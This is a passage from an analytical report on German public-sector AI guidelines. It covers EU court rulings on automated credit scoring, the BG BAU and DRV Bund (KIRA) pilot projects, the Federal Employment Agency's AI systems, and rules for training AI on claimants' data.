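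The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since narrowed the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case, saw that she might get no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

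The CJEU closed this loophole by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract (quoted in *The Rating of a Natural Person's Creditworthiness by a Credit Rating Agency*, 2024). A commentary on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of the facts, in which a low score almost always led to a refusal.

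How far this applies to public authorities is less certain. The case involved three parties, whereas an employment office that runs its own tool both produces the score and makes the decision, so it can't claim that someone else holds the information. But DataGuidance reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a broad view on the day of the judgment, writing that suggestions from AI systems could count as decisions if they play a significant role. On that reading, the results of Poland's former profiling system would probably count as decisions, since staff hardly ever changed them.

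Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an agency would probably also need a law that authorises a suggestion classified in this way. It is unclear whether section 31a of Book X would cover a score that an official then adopts.

The SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much an explanation must contain. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) did, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment, and the assessment company told her little more than that it had given certain personal data equal weight. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose, among other things, the formula, the values it had assigned to her and a list of scores from the surrounding year.

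The CJEU required the company to describe the "procedure and principles" so that the customer could tell which of her data it had used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). If a company believes that this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). This requirement is close to the network's own standard, and a well-made counterfactual could largely meet it.

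The two judgments do not cover suggestions that an official properly examines and sometimes rejects. An agency whose caseworkers review suggestions this way may therefore owe claimants less explanation under the GDPR than one whose caseworkers approve every suggestion. Under the guidelines, the first agency's claimants receive notice and explanation beyond what the GDPR guarantees, but only if the agency keeps its voluntary commitment.

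## How far the agencies took the guidelines up

The best-documented uses of the guidelines are in two AI "lighthouse projects", which the BMAS funded as models for other agencies. The ministry wanted to show that agencies with no experience of AI could introduce it quickly, so it picked projects that could finish within a year. Wichman reports that both applied the guidelines consistently. Both systems help officials check employers, so the projects do not show how well the guidelines work for benefit claims or job placement.

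### Which building firms to inspect

BG BAU, the accident insurer for the construction industry, has about 500 inspectors. Since December 2023 an AI system has suggested which firms most urgently need their advice. It looks for patterns in accident records, safety defects that inspectors found earlier, attendance at seminars and basic company data.

Before they had the system, inspectors working from the available data correctly identified a firm as risky in about 35% of cases. Wichman writes that the system nearly doubled this hit rate, which would put it just under 70%. Her wording could mean either that almost 70 of every 100 firms selected turn out to be risky, or that inspectors now recognise almost 70 of every 100 risky firms.

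The difference is large. If 1,000 firms are dangerous and the inspectors can visit 500 firms a year, then on the first reading they used to reach 175 dangerous firms and now reach almost 350, but more than 650 still get no visit. On the second reading, they would know of almost 700 dangerous firms but have time to visit only 500. Wichman does not explain how BG BAU established which firms were really risky.

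The network's warning about skewed records applies to BG BAU, which mostly learns of safety defects at firms its inspectors have visited. A dangerous firm that nobody has inspected looks free of defects, so a system that relied heavily on past defects would keep sending inspectors to firms they already know. Accident reports reduce the problem because they arrive whether or not an inspector has visited. BG BAU could measure the remaining bias by inspecting a few randomly chosen firms that the system ranked low, but it is unclear whether it does.

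### Where to look in an employer audit

The project at the DRV Bund, the federal pension insurer, is KIRA, short for "AI for risk-based employer audits". Pension insurers audit every employer at least once every four years to check whether it has paid the right social contributions. The DRV Bund carries out about 400,000 of these audits a year with 1,724 staff, or roughly 232 per person, which leaves less than a day for each.

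Auditors already get hints from simple rule-based programs, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's labour committee report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales* (2025). KIRA uses machine learning to search payroll and accounting data for anomalies, such as unusually high or low amounts. It estimates how likely a violation is, and the DRV Bund also wants it to mark the relevant place in the files. The auditor decides what an anomaly means legally and how the audit continues.

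This design fits the network's advice on human control quite well. The auditor gets a probability and an indication of where to look, rather than a conclusion to confirm, and can check the underlying documents.

The safeguards are weaker for files that KIRA does not flag. Wichman expects auditors to close audits without anomalies especially quickly and to use the time for difficult cases. Auditors can save this time only by examining unflagged files less closely, so KIRA in effect takes over part of the check. Wichman does not mention the sample check that the network suggests for such cases.

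Errors in these audits can hurt employees as well as employers. The audits are also meant to ensure that employees are correctly insured, so someone can lose pension rights if a mistake is overlooked. KPMG Law advises companies to prepare for audits that use KIRA by searching their records on outside contractors for signs that the contractors are really employees. A wrong flag could therefore draw a genuine freelancer into a dispute about their status, though an auditor would have to agree with the flag first.

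### KIRA's legal basis and status

The DRV Bund presented KIRA at a Berlin business association's event in January 2025 (Zettl, 2025, *A start-up with 130 years of experience*). According to the labour committee, the DRV Bund was still piloting the system for its own audits in November 2025.

Extending KIRA to the other pension insurers required a change in the law. The DRV Bund complained in its *Stellungnahme der Deutschen Rentenversicherung Bund* (2025), a submission to the committee, that a draft bill of August 2025 had contained the necessary clause but the government's final bill did not. The committee restored the clause on 5 November. The new section 28p(8a) of Book IV of the Social Code makes the DRV Bund responsible for the AI analysis and has it pass the results to whichever pension insurer conducts the audit. The Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), the federal law gazette, published the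 act the same year. It is unclear whether KIRA moved from the pilot to regular operation in 2026.

Employer audits are a fairly easy place to start, for reasons the committee gave. It argued that the analysis is proportionate because the insurers audit every employer anyway and because employers can avoid violations by obeying the law. The second argument would not justify a system that assesses people's need for support, since nobody can avoid illness or redundancy by obeying the law.

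### What the projects did with the guidelines

Wichman gives details on one part of the guidelines, participation. Both agencies involved their staff from the start of development, took their needs into account and trained them. The ministry also provided outside experts to help agencies apply the guidelines.

She is much less specific about the rest, and does not say where either agency placed its system in the criticality matrix, whether it tested for bias, or what it told the employers concerned. The agencies may have taken all these steps, but outsiders cannot check that from her description.

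The higher hit rate at BG BAU does not show that the guidelines worked, because the project also had federal money, expert help, a tight schedule and newly combined data, any of which could explain the improvement. A fair test would compare the project with similar ones that did not use the guidelines. The guidelines also aim at fairness and human control, which a hit rate does not measure.

There appears to be no independent evaluation of how the agencies apply the guidelines. The main account comes from Wichman, who headed the network and works for the ministry that funded the guidelines and the projects. Her figures may well be right, but she had an interest in presenting the projects as successes.

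### AI at the Federal Employment Agency

The BA matters more for claimants than either lighthouse project. In January 2026 it listed its most important AI systems in *Die derzeit wichtigsten KI-Anwendungen in der Bundesagentur für Arbeit* (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2026), with about twenty in use and ten in preparation. Many are internal, such as those that help programmers write code, but several affect benefits or job placement.

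| Area | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Child benefit | Recognises certificates of university enrolment and vocational training | The BA calls it partial automation or decision support |
| Allowance for benefit recipients who start work (Einstiegsgeld) | Recognises employment contracts, extracts their contents and helps give applicants feedback | Jobcentre staff process the case with its help |
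| Job placement | Suggests how to enter details from job advertisements in the placement software | Placement staff confirm or correct the suggestions |
| Advice | Finds information in the BA's internal knowledge | Staff use it to prepare for conversations |

Most of the systems in the table read or retrieve documents, and none of the listed systems ranks jobseekers or predicts their chances of finding work. The risk depends on what happens after an error, as in the network's example of a completeness check, but the list does not include that information.

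These systems also do not prove that the guidelines changed anything. In 2022 the network cited the recognition of enrolment certificates as an example of AI already in use, so that system predates the guidelines. The guidelines may have influenced the later systems, but the BA does not mention the guidelines in the list.

The BA has considered more ambitious uses of AI. In June 2023 its chief information officer named new ways of matching people with jobs and "individual predictions and recommendations" among the things AI could make possible (Schmitz 2023, *KI Strategie und Anwendungsfälle im Public Sector*). The *Digitalisierungsstrategie der Arbeits- und Sozialverwaltung*, a strategy up to 2030 that the BMAS wrote with seven agencies, then named a further lighthouse project at the BA, in which an AI system would support placement staff by comparing the skills employers ask for with those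 applicants have. Such a system would test the guidelines far better than KIRA does, because a poor match can mean that a jobseeker never learns of a suitable vacancy. It is unclear what became of the project, and the 2026 list contains no system that fits the description.

Two other plans in the strategy would also affect individuals directly. The BA wants to use automatically generated suggestions for decisions to speed up advance approvals for foreign workers. The accident insurers want to use AI in managing injured people's treatment. The guidelines would cover the BA's plan even if the suggestions came from a conventional program.

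### The agency's own ethics rules

The BA does not depend on the network for its rules. Schmitz's slides, from seven months after the guidelines came out, show that the BA has its own data-ethics guideline, a data-ethics committee and a team of experts. The BA assesses the risks of every potential AI application and follows set procedures for each system from the first idea to daily operation.

Neither Schmitz's short slide deck nor the 2026 list of systems mentions the network's guidelines. This proves little, since neither would necessarily name every rule that applies. The BA belonged to the network and may have built the shared principles into its own. It clearly has its own system, but there is no public evidence that it uses the criticality matrix or the network's checklists.

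Wichman presents the shared guidelines as a way to spare each agency from writing and updating its own. This helps small members most, such as the artists' social insurance fund. The BA is large enough to maintain its own rules, and a standing committee could be stricter than a voluntary checklist. The committee could also separate the people who assess a system from those who want to build it, which the network's instructions for the matrix do not require. How much this helps depends on whether the committee can stop a project, which Schmitz's slides do not show.

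*KI für das Gemeinwohl* (2024), a talk by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (BA) at a local education conference, puts the agency's loss through retirement between 2022 and 2032 at about 36,000 of 93,800 full-time posts. This gives the BA a strong reason to automate, but it also makes it harder to guarantee caseworkers the time that the network considers necessary for real human control.

It is also unclear how consistently the BA informs citizens when AI helped with their case. The network wanted a notice in the decision letter. The BA's *Informationen zur Datenerhebung nach Art. 13 und 14 DSGVO* explains only in general terms how the agency handles personal data, so a parent cannot learn from it whether AI read the certificate in their own application. In its strategy, the BMAS promised a public register of AI systems in use or in preparation, which would come close to the central website that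 the network recommended. The 2026 list is a partial substitute that describes what each system does in a sentence or two but gives no error rates.

### Training AI on claimants' data

Public criticism has focused more on the law around the guidelines than on the guidelines themselves. The act that gave KIRA its legal basis also lets social authorities train, validate and test AI with personal data they collected for other purposes. This is a substantial exception to the network's principle that data should be used only for its original purpose.

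The exception applies only if the authority needs the data, anonymised data would distort the results, and the AI serves one of the authority's own statutory tasks. The authority must replace names and other direct identifiers with pseudonyms, restrict access and set a deadline for deleting the data. It may also obtain pseudonymised data from other social authorities if the data are relevant to its work.

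The labour committee justified the rule by arguing that training a model normally has no consequences for the people in the data, because it produces no decision about any of them. The left-wing party Die Linke proposed an amendment to delete the rule, objecting that it was too general, did not require people's informed consent, and did not rule out harmful uses such as "predictive policing" in the welfare system. The Greens supported the amendment, but the other parties on the committee voted it down.

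Die Linke is right that the clause does not limit the purpose much. Detecting benefit fraud is a statutory task, so an agency could train a model to identify suspicious claimants. But the committee stressed that permission to develop a system does not settle whether an agency may use it on real cases, which is a separate legal question, as KIRA shows. The safeguard is therefore weaker during training than during use, when most of the harm to individuals would occur.

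The rule could also help agencies follow the guidelines. An agency can detect unfair results only by testing a system on realistic data, and the committee expects developers to check for possible bias during such tests. The act reduces the legal risk of these tests but does not require agencies to publish the results.

The DRV Bund wanted stricter limits on private suppliers because it feared becoming dependent on them and losing control of the data. It proposed that agencies should in principle use only models they train and supervise themselves, and that contractors should see only anonymised or pseudonymised data. The committee's text requires data to be pseudonymised but leaves out the rule on models trained in-house.

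### The working aids and the missing revision

The lighthouse projects led to additions to the guidelines. Outside experts helped develop working aids that divide the recommendations into tasks for each role in a project, such as the project leader, the people managing the change for staff, and the technical specialists. This division addresses a practical weakness of the guidelines, since a checklist for a whole project can leave everyone assuming that a colleague will deal with a difficult question. The aids also include good examples and methods for estimating the effort involved. In 2025 Wichman announced that they would soon be available on the Policy Lab's website, but it is unclear whether they have appeared.

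She also called the guidelines a living document and described adapting them to the AI Act as a major milestone still to come. No revised version appears to have followed, and the 2022 text remains in circulation. A revision has become less urgent because the act's duties for high-risk systems were postponed to December 2027. Agencies planning systems now would still benefit from one, since they have to work out for themselves how a position in the matrix relates to the legal risk classes.

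The OECD database's entry, *Guidelines for the Use of AI in the Administrative Work* (2025), by contrast, lists the initiative as inactive and complete, running from 2021 to 2023. Germany's contact point added the entry in October 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it in December. The two descriptions are compatible if "complete" refers to the drafting and first trials of the guidelines. The network's workshops continued until at least June 2025, so the group did not dissolve in 2023. But a living document needs new versions, and by that measure the OECD's description fits the evidence better than Wichman's.

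### Newer guidance from the digital ministry

Agencies can now also use the AI guidelines that the federal ministry for digital affairs (BMDS) publishes for the federal administration. These include principles on revealing as little data as possible, entering data responsibly and complying with data protection law. An annex covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which came out a month after the network finished its own guidelines. The annex is useful for an agency like the BA, which offers all its staff generative AI for drafting texts and working with documents.

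The BMDS's *KI-Guide* of November 2025 is closer in form to the network's practical chapters. It guides an authority through each phase of an AI project, with questions grouped under four themes, and acknowledges that its coverage of the later phases is incomplete. Authorities that need more help can contact the ministry's staffed advice centre for AI, which may be more useful to a small agency than another set of questions.

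The network's guidelines still have the advantage of being written for benefit offices. General guidance for the whole administration is less likely to cover those offices' particular problems. It is unclear how the federal documents formally relate to the network's guidelines, or which an insurer should follow if they conflict with each other or with its own rules.
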